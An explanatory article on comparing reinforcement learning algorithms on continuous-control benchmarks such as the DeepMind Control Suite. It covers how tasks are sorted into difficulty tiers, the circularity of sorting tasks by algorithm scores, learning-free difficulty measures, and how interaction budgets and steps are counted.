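# Difficulty tiers and fixed data budgets in comparisons of reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous control

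## Continuous control suites and what a fair comparison requires

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using only a numerical score as feedback. In continuous control, the program moves a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker or a robot arm, by setting the effort of each motor to any value within a range, rather than choosing from a few fixed actions. Researchers who propose a new algorithm for these problems usually compare it with older ones on a standard set of tasks. To make the comparison fair, they sort the tasks into difficulty tiers, such as easy, medium and hard, and give every algorithm the same interaction budget, which is the number of simulation steps it may use to train on a task.

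### How an agent learns to move a body

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and chooses an action, which is a list of numbers with one entry per motor. The environment then advances one step and returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that rates the current situation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current work it is almost always a neural network. An episode is the series of steps from a fresh starting pose to the next reset, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

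A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so what it can learn next depends on what it has already learned. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, name this loop as a major obstacle to fair comparison. They also explain that the same algorithm yields different results from run to run because the neural network starts from random weights and each agent then encounters a different stream of experience.

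A training run starts from random weights and continues to the end of the budget, with its random choices fixed by a number called the seed. The learning curve plots return against environment steps. It shows the final return and how early the return rises, which reflects sample efficiency. Curves can cross, so an algorithm that leads at 100,000 steps may trail at ten million.

### The DeepMind Control Suite

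Learning curves from different groups are hard to compare unless they come from the same tasks. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) complained that the field had no commonly adopted benchmark, which made progress hard to measure. They published 31 tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to steering a simulated ant through a maze. The control tasks in OpenAI's Gym, a library of test environments from the same year, became the usual choice. In January 2018, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) introduced another set of tasks in *DeepMind Control Suite*. The suite included equivalents of nearly all the Gym's simulated bodies, added many more, and used one reward structure throughout.

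The suite runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes, in small time steps, how jointed bodies move and collide. Smaller steps make the simulation more stable but require more computation, and learning agents are good at exploiting any instability that remains.

Tassa and colleagues distinguish a domain, which is a physical model, from a task, which is that model with a particular goal and starting condition. In the cart-pole domain, a cart carries a freely swinging pole that starts near upright in the balance task and pointing down in the swing-up task. The humanoid, a body with 21 joints, has stand, walk and run tasks that differ only in the target speed, which is 0, 1 or 10 metres per second. They put tasks that some learning agent had solved in a benchmarking set, and most of the others in an extra set.

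Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step. (One domain, a chain of sliding masses with a quadratic reward, breaks the rule and stays out of the benchmark.) The designers' main tool for this is a function named tolerance. It takes a measured quantity, such as the height of the torso, and an interval of acceptable values. Inside the interval the output is 1. Outside it the output is 0, unless the designer adds a margin $m$, in which case the output falls off smoothly and reaches a chosen value $v$ at distance $m$ from the interval. With a Gaussian fall-off, for instance, the reward at distance $d$ is

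$$r = v^{(d/m)^2}$$

so that with $v = 0.1$ a body that misses by half the margin still earns about 0.56. Designers can average several such terms or multiply them, and the result stays between 0 and 1. Multiplication turns the terms into joint requirements, since a zero in one of them cancels the others.

Some tasks have a sparse reward, one that takes only the values 0 and 1. In the ball-in-cup task, the reward is 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise, so an agent has to catch the ball by accident before it has anything to learn from.

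No task in the benchmark ends early. A walker that falls over stays in the simulation and keeps receiving whatever reward its posture gives. In principle the objective is the average reward over unlimited time, but nobody can measure that, so Tassa and colleagues used episodes of exactly 1,000 steps. A million environment steps therefore always make 1,000 episodes, however well the algorithm performs. When episode length varies, it matters whether a comparison fixes the number of steps or episodes. Patterson and colleagues count steps because, in a maze where the episode ends at the goal, a fixed number of episodes would give a slow explorer far more experience than a quick one.

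The algorithms also optimise a slightly different quantity from the one researchers report. They usually optimise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward $i$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, while researchers report the undiscounted sum.

Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the return is between 0 and 1,000 on every task. For the cheetah, a flat running body, the reward is forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1, so a steady 5 metres per second earns 500. The full 1,000 is mostly out of reach because a body needs time to get into position. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, a later paper on the software around the suite, wrote that one can confidently call any score below 800 sub-optimal. Yet Tassa and colleagues (2018) had judged scores of up to 600 on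 the acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at its second joint, to be probably close to the upper bound, since swinging up takes so long. These statements conflict for the acrobot, so it is safer to assume that the practical maximum differs from task to task.

A shared scale makes returns easy to average across tasks. A mean has no clear meaning if one task rewards distance covered and another subtracts penalties for wasted effort, but if every task runs from 0 to 1,000, anyone can average the returns to get one figure per algorithm. The suite's designers wanted this, and in 2018 they plotted mean return over the whole suite to show how general an algorithm is. In 2020 Tassa and colleagues listed ease of averaging among the merits of the common limits. The average is appealing because it reduces more than two dozen learning curves to a ranking.

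Each task also comes in two forms, which differ in what the agent observes. By default the agent receives state features such as positions and velocities, ranging from 3 numbers for the pendulum to 137 for the largest humanoid. In the benchmark tasks, a single such observation is enough to recover the full physical state. The agent can instead receive pixels, which in the 2018 experiments were colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Because a still image doesn't show speed, the agent received three consecutive frames at a time. An agent that learns from pixels has to work out where the body is before it can control it, and sometimes the camera view makes that impossible. Tassa and colleagues suspected that on the swimming tasks no single view captured both the target and the details of the body. "Walker, run" from features and "walker, run" from pixels therefore share their physics and reward but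 are different learning problems, and a score on one can't be used to judge a score on the other.

### Acme and the algorithms

Acme is DeepMind's open library of reinforcement learning agents and components for building new ones. In the release announcement, Google DeepMind's *Acme* (1 June 2020), the developers put reproducible results first among their goals. The accompanying paper, *Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020), splits an agent into an actor that gathers experience, a replay buffer that stores it and a learner that updates the networks, so that the same code can run on one machine or many. A rate limiter keeps the ratio of learning to acting near a chosen value, and the developers recommended it to help compare agents fairly when they run at different scales. They tested their agents on several benchmarks, including the Control Suite, though the paper gives the maximum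 return on the suite as 100 when the suite's own definition makes it 1,000. Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 version of the paper added more algorithms and expanded the coverage of learning from fixed datasets and from demonstrations.

Eight algorithms recur in the literature on these tasks. Most train two networks together, a policy and a critic that estimates the return that will follow from a situation or an action. Many also reuse stored experience, but A3C and PPO learn only from data just collected by the current policy or one very close to it.

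| Name | What it stands for | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient | Moves a policy without randomness towards actions that the critic rates higher |
| D4PG | Distributed Distributional Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients | Extends DDPG with parallel actors and a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns |
| A3C | Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic | Lets many parallel workers update shared networks, each at its own pace |
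| SAC | Soft Actor-Critic | Adds a bonus for randomness in the policy to the usual objective |
| PPO | Proximal Policy Optimization | Limits how far each update can move the policy |
| MPO | Maximum a posteriori Policy Optimization | Gives more weight to actions the critic rates highly and fits the policy to them, close to its previous version |
| Dreamer | A name, not an abbreviation | Learns a predictive model of the environment and trains the policy on sequences that the model generates |
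| DrQ-v2 | Data-regularized Q, version 2 | Adapts DDPG to pixels and shifts the images at random during training |

### The premises of the fairness argument

Suppose researchers train algorithms A and B for the same number of steps on each task and find that A has the higher mean return on the medium and hard tiers. To conclude from these results that A is the better algorithm for difficult control problems, they also need the following premises.

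1. The tiers track difficulty, so that a task with the label "hard" really is harder to learn than one with the label "medium".
2. An equal number of steps gives A and B an equal opportunity to learn.
3. The researchers tuned A and B with equal care when they chose the hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed during training, such as the learning rate.
4. The difference between A and B is not chance, and a fresh set of seeds would leave A ahead.
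5. The scores have room to differ, which they lack when both algorithms sit near the maximum or near zero.
6. The combined number weighs the tasks sensibly, so that a lead in the mean reflects a lead that matters.

Equal tuning and the role of chance need separate entries, although both concern how a score depends on something besides the algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of learning from fixed datasets, says that tuning and repetition over seeds "answer different questions". Across its full set of runs, the choice of hyperparameters caused more variation than the seed did. Running more seeds shows how consistent one configuration is, but it doesn't make a comparison fair if a competing algorithm's learning rate was never tuned.

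### Better algorithm or higher-scoring implementation

How many of these premises a comparison needs depends on whether its readers want to know which algorithm is better or which published implementation, with its particular code and settings, scored higher on these tasks.

Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm "unspecified" if any of its hyperparameters are still open and "fully specified" once they all have values. An agent is a single individual that the algorithm produces. They compare the three to a species of rat, a subspecies and one rat in a maze. A learning curve always comes from individual agents, and an average over many seeds supports a claim about the fully specified algorithm. But a name such as SAC usually refers to the unspecified algorithm, and a claim about that has to cover hyperparameter settings that the experiment may never have tried.

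Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that performance often depends more on hyperparameters than on the mathematics that defines an algorithm. In one example, from Atari games, the developers of a method named SimPLe reported that it outperformed an older algorithm, Rainbow, when each had only 100,000 steps. When other researchers tuned Rainbow properly for that setting, it performed significantly better. The original comparison therefore showed which implementation scored higher, but did not establish that SimPLe was the better algorithm.

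Someone who wants to download working code may need only the record of implementations, which takes less evidence to establish. Tuning and computation need not be equal, but the lead has to hold when the seeds change, and any pooling of tasks has to be sensible. The people who built the suite and Acme claimed little more than this for their own results. In 2018 Tassa and colleagues ran a simple grid search for each algorithm, kept one group of settings for all tasks, and offered the scores as "a starting point for comparison". Hoffman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their curves were "not meant to establish a strict hierarchy", because adjusting the hyperparameters for each environment could improve the agents further.

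## How tasks are sorted into easy, medium and hard

In 2018 the DeepMind Control Suite had no difficulty tiers, only benchmarking and extra sets, though papers often report a score on its "hard" tasks as if the tiers were part of the suite. Tassa and colleagues ran several agents on the tasks and revised each design until the physics was stable and at least one agent solved it in the intended way. A place in the benchmarking set therefore means that some agent can learn the task. It doesn't show how hard the task is compared with others in the set, which includes both a pendulum with one motor and a humanoid with 21.

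The current dm_control software has lists named EASY and HARD. Tessl's *Environment Suite*, a third-party guide to the package, describes EASY as suitable for initial testing and HARD as meant for advanced evaluation. The guide doesn't name the tasks in either list or explain how they were chosen, and it shows no medium list. Researchers who used the suite later created the three-tier schemes in the literature, and they sorted the tasks by different rules.

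### "Easy" and "hard" in task names

Some tasks also have "easy" or "hard" in their names. In the reacher domain, a two-link arm has to bring its tip to a target, and the easy and hard tasks differ only in the size of the target. In galilai-group's documentation for its own adjustable versions of the tasks, the target has a radius of 0.05 in the easy task and 0.015 in the hard one. In the finger domain, a finger has to turn a hinged body until the body's tip overlaps a target, which is smaller in "turn hard" than in "turn easy".

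Within such a pair, it is clear which task is easier. The reacher's reward is 1 while the tip is in the target and 0 otherwise, so any position that earns the reward with the small target also earns it with a large target around the same centre. An agent that learns from features does not observe the target's size, so a given policy moves the arm identically in both tasks, and its return on the easy one is at least as high. But this argument applies only within a pair, and "reacher, easy" may still be harder to learn than a walking task with no difficulty label in its name.

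"Easy" and "hard" have a different meaning in the point-mass domain, where the hard task requires memory. The agent pushes a small mass across a plane towards the centre. In the easy task, each of the two motors pushes along one axis. In the hard task, the simulator draws a new random mapping from motors to directions for every episode, so the agent has to find out what its motors do before it can steer. A policy that uses only the current observation can't solve this task, however long it trains. Tassa and colleagues left the hard task out of the benchmarking set.

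### The published sorting rules

For the 2020 Acme paper, Hoffman and colleagues sorted the suite into four groups, trivial, easy, medium and hard, "according to the complexity of control". They do not define the phrase, and their text does not list which tasks belong to which group, so a reader cannot apply the rule to a new task. The closest thing to an explanation is their description of the suite, which runs from simple problems "with a single degree of freedom", such as the cart-pole and the pendulum, to complex bodies with many joints. That suggests they had the number of moving parts in mind. (A cart-pole actually has two degrees of freedom, the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, though it has only one motor.)

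A year later, Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) gave a more explicit rule in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, which presented DrQ-v2, an algorithm that adapts DDPG to pixel input. They sorted 24 tasks by sample complexity, the number of environment steps an algorithm needs to reach near-optimal performance. They allowed one million steps on each easy task, three million on each medium task and thirty million on each hard one. They wanted other researchers to concentrate on the medium and hard tiers.

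| Tier | Tasks | Numbers in the state | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | Cart-pole balance, cart-pole balance (sparse), cart-pole swing-up, ball-in-cup catch, finger spin, hopper stand, pendulum swing-up, walker stand, walker walk | 2 to 18 | 1 to 6 |
| Medium (12) | Acrobot swing-up, cart-pole swing-up (sparse), cheetah run, finger turn easy, finger turn hard, hopper hop, quadruped walk, quadruped run, reach duplo, reacher easy, reacher hard, walker run | 4 to 56 | 1 to 12 |
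| Hard (3) | Humanoid stand, humanoid walk, humanoid run | 54 | 21 |

In the original table, the difficulty cell for the ordinary cart-pole swing-up mistakenly contains the word "dense", which describes its reward. The task belongs in the easy tier because it has a budget of one million steps and is needed to reach the stated count of nine easy tasks. Two of the bodies are newer than the 2018 suite paper's benchmark. DeepMind (2020) announced the quadruped, a four-legged walker, as a new domain, and "reach duplo", in which a robot arm reaches for a toy brick, belongs to a separate collection of manipulation tasks.

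The sorting rule is easier to examine in symbols. Let $G_A(k, n)$ be the average return of algorithm $A$ on task $k$ after $n$ environment steps, and let $g_k$ be the return that counts as near-optimal on that task. The sample complexity is

$$N_A(k) = \min\{\, n : G_A(k, n) \ge g_k \,\}$$

and the tier depends on the range in which $N_A(k)$ falls. To repeat the sorting, a researcher would need the algorithm $A$, the thresholds $g_k$ and the boundaries between the ranges. Yarats and colleagues specify none of them. The step allowances hint at the boundaries, but an allowance is the length of a training run and does not show when an algorithm reached the threshold.

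In DrQ-v2, a task's tier affects how the agent trains on it as well as the heading under which its score appears. The agent explores by adding random noise to its actions, and it reduces this noise over 100,000 steps on easy tasks, 500,000 on medium tasks and two million on hard ones.

Later experiments from state features grouped tasks by the body being controlled. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a network design that keeps improving as the networks grow, put the humanoid and dog tasks in a hard group and its other Control Suite tasks in a single group. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), which presented the successor, SimbaV2, kept this division. Anyone can apply the rule without training anything, but it puts tasks as different as balancing a pole that starts upright and making a quadruped run together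 in the easier group.

Other designers build the levels into the tasks. In the Real-World RL suite, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) added problems that real machines have, such as delays, noise and failing sensors, to Control Suite tasks at easy, medium and hard strengths. A task's level then depends on settings that its designers chose and can publish in full. Added observation noise, at least, cannot raise the best achievable return, because an agent with clean observations could always add the noise itself. Harder settings may not always take longer to learn, though, since noise in the actions can also help an agent explore. The levels apply only to versions of the same task, so a humanoid at the easy level may well be harder than a cart-pole at the hard level.

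### Tasks that do not fit the rules

The acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance, is hard to classify with any rule based on the body. In the DrQ-v2 table it has four state dimensions and one motor, the same as the cart-pole, but Tassa and colleagues warned that it is not an easy control problem despite its low dimension. It is difficult because it has too few motors. The motor at the second joint can't directly lift the first link, so the agent has to pump energy into the system through a sequence of well-timed swings and then catch the body at a point where it tends to fall.

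Yarats and colleagues put the acrobot in the medium tier, but when discussing their results they name it among the harder tasks, with the quadruped and the humanoid. A rule based on near-optimal performance needs a threshold that varies by task. Even a very good acrobot policy may score only about 600, so a uniform threshold of 800 would make $N_A(k)$ infinite and rank the acrobot as harder than the humanoid. Setting a threshold for each task requires an estimate of the best possible return, and for most of these tasks nobody knows the exact value.

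State size does not predict difficulty even among the larger bodies. The table lists 56 state dimensions for the quadruped and 54 for the humanoid, yet the quadruped is medium and the humanoid is hard. The number of motors is consistent with this ranking, at 12 for the quadruped and 21 for the humanoid. But it cannot explain why the walker's stand and walk tasks are easy and its run task is medium, because the body is identical in all three.

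"Reacher, easy" is in the medium tier although the arm has only two motors. One likely reason is that the reward is 1 inside the target and 0 outside, so an untrained arm gets no feedback as it moves closer. The table in the DrQ-v2 paper nevertheless lists the reward as dense, which means graded. The target also moves from episode to episode. Yarats and colleagues suggest that tasks with such varied starting conditions, including the reacher and humanoid tasks, require the agent to keep more old experience. When they enlarged the replay buffer from 100,000 to one million entries, performance on "reacher, hard" improved considerably.

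The two cart-pole swing-up tasks show that a task's tier depends on more than the body being controlled. They have the same cart, pole and goal, and differ only in their reward. The easy task has a dense reward that increases as the pole rises, while the medium task has a sparse reward that stays at zero until the pole is nearly upright and the cart is near the centre.

Sparse reward is not a reliable sign of difficulty either. The sparse version of cart-pole balance is easy because the pole starts near upright and the agent collects rewards from its first steps. Ball-in-cup catch and pendulum swing-up, which the table marks as sparse, are also easy. Difficulty seems to depend on how often an untrained agent comes across the reward by accident, which is affected by the starting position and the physics as well as the reward function.

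What the agent observes can make an even larger difference. On "humanoid, stand", Tassa and colleagues reported that D4PG nearly solved the task when it learned from features, with a return of 946.5, but made almost no progress from pixels, with a return of 8.6. The body and the reward were the same, so no single difficulty label for the task can be right for both kinds of input. Hoffman and colleagues used one set of labels for both, although they ran only the trivial, easy and medium groups from pixels. The DrQ-v2 tiers come from pixel experiments, so there are no grounds for assuming that their order still holds when a paper applies them to agents that learn from features.

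### The circularity objection

If difficulty is the amount of training that an algorithm needs, then the tiers describe the algorithms of a particular year as much as they describe the tasks. $N_A(k)$ depends on the algorithm $A$, so tasks may change places under a newer algorithm even if the simulator stays the same. The replay buffer result shows that changing a single setting of one algorithm can also make tasks change places.

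How hard a task appears can also depend on the algorithm, even among algorithms from the same period. Yarats and colleagues compared DrQ-v2 with DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer, on 12 of the 24 tasks. The two algorithms needed similar amounts of data on many of them, but DreamerV2 did better on several, including acrobot swing-up and "finger, turn hard". Sorting the tasks by DreamerV2's learning curves might therefore put those two in an easier tier.

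The Acme paper uses a similar rule in an experiment with Atari games. Hoffman and colleagues trained agents on stored data from nine games and graded each game by how well the agent that had produced the data performed. They graded four games as easy, four as medium and one, *Double Dunk*, as hard. This is reasonable for an experiment on learning from that agent's data, but the grades depend on that agent's performance, and another agent could have produced a different list. The paper therefore uses "easy", "medium" and "hard" both for control tasks, which it sorts by a property of the task, and for Atari games, which it sorts by an algorithm's score.

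The circularity distorts the comparison when researchers sort the tasks by the scores of an algorithm that they then include in it. Suppose algorithms A and B are equally good overall. Each scores 700 on half of the tasks and 300 on the other half, and A's scores are unrelated to B's. If a researcher defines the hard tier as the tasks on which B scored 300, B's mean on that tier is 300 by definition. A's mean is about 500, so A appears to be about 200 points better on hard tasks. On the easy tier, B leads by the same margin. Sorting by A's scores instead would reverse both leads.

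In the DrQ-v2 comparison, Yarats and colleagues describe the three humanoid tasks in the hard tier as previously unsolvable by model-free methods, which learn without a predictive model of the environment. The older algorithms compared on that tier were all model-free, so they were bound to look worse than a new one that succeeded. The success was a real advance, since no model-free algorithm had controlled the humanoid from pixels before. But results on this tier are not independent evidence that the advantage of DrQ-v2 grows with difficulty, because the failures of similar algorithms had helped to define which tasks counted as hard.

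Sorting tasks by how current algorithms perform is defensible because people who choose test tasks usually want to know where those algorithms still struggle. A task on which every algorithm succeeds within a few minutes is useless for comparing them, whatever its physics. The dependence on $A$ is therefore no defect for this purpose, which Yarats and colleagues shared. But the labels need a date, the form of observation and the names of the algorithms used to assign them, and they become outdated as algorithms improve. Without those details, "hard" looks like a permanent property of the task, and a lead on the hard tier looks like skill at difficult control in general.

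Sorting the tasks with algorithms outside the comparison is an easy precaution against the distortion in the example with A and B. The tiers then don't depend directly on the scores of either algorithm being compared. This helps less when the sorting algorithms are closely related to one of the two, since related algorithms tend to fail on the same tasks.

### Measuring difficulty without a learning algorithm

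A more ambitious reply to the objection is to measure difficulty without any learning. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated thousands of small neural networks with random weights, let each one control the task for several episodes without training, and examined the distribution of scores. Because no learning algorithm is involved, the scores don't depend on the choice of algorithm or learning rate.

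The distribution of scores across random networks indicates how hard a task is. If a fair share of the networks score well, even a simple learning algorithm should manage the task. If nearly all of them get the same low score and a few get a high one, good policies exist but an algorithm has little to guide it towards them. The variation in one network's scores between episodes shows how much depends on luck, such as the starting position. Small untrained networks often performed well on classic control tasks from OpenAI's Gym, which showed that a few popular benchmarks were trivial. On cart-pole, for example, some random networks keep the pole up for the full episode.

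These results do not transfer directly to the Control Suite, even for tasks with the same name. In the Gym's acrobot task, the episode ends once the agent swings the tip above a line, whereas the suite's acrobot has to reach the upright position and stay there.

The method also works poorly on the tasks where people most want a measurement. Let $p$ be the share of random networks that reach a good score. A researcher who tries 10,000 networks and finds no success can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that $p$ is below about 3 in 10,000. A task on which one network in a million succeeds therefore looks the same as one on which one in a billion does. Partial scores help if the reward is dense, but under a sparse reward every failure scores zero. A tiny $p$ also doesn't imply that learning is slow. A network with thousands of randomly guessed weights must very rarely make a humanoid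 stand up, yet D4PG learned to do it from features because it could follow small improvements, which random guessing can't do.

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) built on random policies in *Policy Information Capacity*, and replaced the inspection of score distributions with a single number. The idea is to ask how much the choice of policy tells us about the return. Let $\Theta$ be the weights of a randomly drawn policy and $R$ the return of one episode. The policy information capacity is the mutual information between them,

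$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the return before anyone knows which policy is acting. The other term is the average uncertainty that remains once the policy is known, and it comes from chance events in the task and from any randomness in the policy's own actions. The difference is large if policies differ in their returns and do so consistently.

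Suppose a task has only two possible returns, 0 and 1,000, and each policy always gets the same one. If half of the policies get 1,000, $H(R)$ is 1 bit and knowing the policy leaves no uncertainty, so the capacity is 1 bit. If only one policy in a thousand gets 1,000, the capacity drops to about 0.011 bits, because randomly chosen policies almost always get the same return. If every policy instead gets 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, $H(R)$ is again 1 bit, but knowing the policy removes none of the uncertainty, so the capacity is zero.

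The example also exposes a weakness. If 999 policies in a thousand succeed, the capacity is again about 0.011 bits, so a trivial task and a nearly impossible one can get the same value. Furuta and colleagues proposed a second measure that takes account of how good the returns are. It replaces $R$ with a variable $O$ that is either 1, for optimal, or 0, with

$$P(O = 1 \mid R) = \exp\left(\frac{R - R_{\max}}{\eta}\right)$$

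where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return and $\eta$ sets how quickly the probability falls for lower returns. This measure ignores differences among uniformly bad policies, which is an improvement if random policies vary a good deal without any of them coming near success. In the two-outcome example, though, it has the same symmetry as the original. Anyone who wants to sort tasks with either number should look at the average return of the random policies as well.

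Furuta and colleagues tested the measures on tasks from the Gym and the Control Suite. The measures correlated more strongly than several alternatives with a normalised score of how well reinforcement learning algorithms solved each task. This is better support than random weight guessing has as a predictor of learning difficulty. The test still relies on the performance of algorithms available at the time, but this objection is weaker here than it is for the tiers, because the measures themselves are calculated without any learning algorithm's score. A researcher can therefore compute them today and check their predictions against algorithms that appear later.

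Both methods still depend on choices about the policies, such as the size of the network and the distribution of its weights. A task can look easier with a network whose random outputs happen to suit it. Smooth, rhythmic outputs would suit running, for instance, and outputs near zero would suit a task that requires holding still. Switching from features to pixels requires a different network. The measured difficulty is therefore relative to a family of random policies, not to a learning algorithm, so it at least does not change each time somebody publishes a better one.

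## How much interaction each task is allowed, and how it is counted

In the DrQ-v2 scheme, a task's tier determines how long an algorithm may train on it, from one million steps on an easy task to thirty million on a hard one. Other papers set a budget without tiers. To interpret either kind of budget, the reader needs to know what counts as a step, because authors use the word for quantities that differ by a factor of two or even four.

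### Environment steps, actor steps and frames

An environment step is one advance of the simulated task, and every episode in the Control Suite has 1,000 of them. An actor step is one decision by the training agent. The two are the same if the agent chooses a new action at every environment step, but many agents hold each action for a few steps. The number of steps for which they hold it is the action repeat. If the action repeat is $k$, then

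$$n_{\text{env}} = k \, n_{\text{actor}}, \qquad \text{episodes} = \frac{n_{\text{env}}}{1000}$$

One million environment steps at an action repeat of 2 are 500,000 decisions and 1,000 episodes. If the million counts actor steps instead, the agent makes a million decisions and the simulator runs for two million steps, or 2,000 episodes. Two papers can therefore both report "1M steps" even though one algorithm had twice as much simulated experience as the other.

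The same confusion can distort a learning curve. Suppose an algorithm reaches a return of 800 after 600,000 environment steps. If its return is plotted against actor steps, the curve reaches 800 at 300,000. Laid over a curve drawn in environment steps, it makes the algorithm look twice as sample-efficient as it is.

Yarats and colleagues used an action repeat of 2 and counted environment steps, which they describe as common practice. This count includes every step the simulator takes. If only decisions counted, an agent could get more experience from the same budget by holding its actions longer, since a million decisions at an action repeat of 4 produce four million steps of movement. On a real robot, wear and running time depend mostly on the movement. Counting decisions, or actor steps, is still useful for measuring how much data the learner receives, because each decision usually adds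 one transition to the replay buffer. DrQ-v2's buffer holds a million transitions. A run on an easy task produces only 500,000, so the buffer keeps them all, while a run on a medium task produces 1.5 million and overwrites the oldest third.

The frame is a unit from work on Atari games, where it means one image of the game and agents usually repeat each action for four frames. The two versions of the Acme paper define "environment step" differently. In 2020, Hoffman and colleagues wrote that each actor step results in four environment steps, so an environment step was one frame. In the 2022 version, they equated 50 million environment steps with 200 million frames, so an environment step was four frames. They explain that the repetition happens "on the environment side". When the code that repeats actions is wrapped around the simulator, a counter outside that wrapper counts one step for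 every four frames. Steps in a control task can also be counted outside such a wrapper.

The "100k" in Atari100k, a well-known Atari benchmark, counts the agent's decisions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the third version of Dreamer, lists the benchmark's budget as 400,000 environment steps, or 100,000 after action repeat. That is about two hours of play. The 100,000 steps in the comparison of SimPLe with Rainbow were also decisions.

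### Why evaluation steps do not count

To draw a learning curve, researchers test the agent at intervals during training. The agent usually acts without exploration noise in these test episodes and does not learn from them. In Acme, a separate evaluator process copies the latest network weights from the learner, runs an episode and records the return. Hoffman and colleagues adopted the term "actor steps" to distinguish training interaction from the evaluator's steps.

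The uncounted evaluation steps can add up. Yarats and colleagues tested DrQ-v2 for ten episodes after every 20,000 environment steps. Over a run of one million steps, that makes 50 evaluations of 10,000 steps each, or half as many steps as training. In the 2018 baselines, Tassa and colleagues tested DDPG for ten episodes every 100,000 steps, which adds only a tenth. If evaluation counted toward the budget, it would use a third of DrQ-v2's million steps and less than a tenth of DDPG's budget, just because the test intervals differed. It makes sense to leave evaluation out, since the budget is meant to limit what an algorithm learns from.

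This reasoning fails if the test results influence which policy the researchers report. Suppose they save the network at every evaluation and publish the best score. The test episodes then help select the policy, and some of the score is luck. Running the selected policy on fresh episodes removes that luck, but the selection still used interaction that the budget doesn't include.

Interaction can also go uncounted because it took place before training. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an existing, imperfect policy, which they call the expert, control parts of the training episodes until the learner no longer needs it. They compared this method with ordinary PPO, among others, and trained everything for 20 million environment steps per task. On the Control Suite, however, the experts were partly trained PPO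 agents and policies from another learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, and the 20 million steps exclude the interaction used to train them. That is reasonable for someone who already has an expert, the case Affinita and colleagues had in mind. Anyone who would first have to train one should include that interaction when comparing the method with PPO.

### Published budgets

Budgets vary as much among recent papers that train agents from state features as among older ones. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SimbaV2 on one million samples per task, a twentieth of the number of steps in the 2026 study by Affinita and colleagues. The table gives budgets in environment steps unless it names another unit.

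| Work | Observations | Tasks | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tassa and colleagues, 2018 | Features and pixels | Control Suite benchmarking set | 100 million |
| Yarats and colleagues, 2021 | Pixels | 24 tasks in three tiers | 1 million (easy), 3 million (medium), 30 million (hard), at action repeat 2 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2022 | Features | Control Suite and Gym tasks, without tiers | 4 million, but 25 million for the humanoid and 10 million for Gym tasks |
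| Hafner and colleagues, 2023 | Pixels | 20 Control Suite tasks | 1 million, at action repeat 2 |
| Hafner and colleagues, 2023 | Features | 18 Control Suite tasks | 500,000, at action repeat 2 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Features | 57 tasks from four suites | 1 million samples |
| Affinita and colleagues, 2026 | Features | 25 Control Suite tasks | 20 million |

Budgets vary widely even for a single body. The humanoid's was 100 million steps in 2018, 30 million from pixels in 2021, 25 million from features in 2022 and one million samples in 2025. A "sample" could mean an environment step or a stored transition, so readers also need the action repeat to convert the last figure.

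The budgets depend partly on what the researchers consider scarce. Tassa and colleagues wrote that they had made no concerted effort to maximise data efficiency, so a budget of 100 million steps suited them. Yarats and colleagues wanted to know how much an algorithm learns from each step, because steps are hard to collect in many applications. Affinita and colleagues worked with simulators that run thousands of copies of a task in parallel on one graphics processor. These simulators generate steps quickly, which favours algorithms such as PPO that need many steps but little computation for each.

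The choice of budget can therefore favor one family of algorithms. The 2022 Acme experiments partly address this. Hoffman and colleagues plotted PPO alongside algorithms that reuse stored data, but they also ran it for 50 million steps with 256 actors and drew its average return over the last five million steps as a horizontal line. Readers can then see how well PPO does both within the common budget and after it has converged.

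### Why harder tasks get more steps

A comparison is informative while the algorithms' learning curves differ. If the data budget is too small, every curve is near zero, and if it is too large, all the competent algorithms may have reached the same maximum. No single budget avoids both problems when one task takes thirty times as much training as another.

According to Yarats and colleagues, DreamerV2 solved the humanoid task from pixels in around 30 million steps, and DrQ-v2 needed about the same. With a budget of one million steps, it would have been hard to tell either of them from an algorithm that never learns the task. Thirty million steps on a cart-pole task, however, would mostly waste computation. DrQ-v2 processes 96 environment steps per second on one graphics processor, so a million steps take 2.9 hours and thirty million take more than 86. For the nine easy tasks with ten seeds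 each, the longer budget would have taken over 7,700 hours instead of about 260.

Every algorithm gets the same number of steps on a given task, so comparisons within a task are as fair as they would be under a single budget. Comparisons across tasks are harder to interpret. Reaching a return of 700 on "humanoid, walk" after thirty million steps is slower learning than reaching 700 on "walker, run" after three million, but both count as 700 in an average over the tiers.

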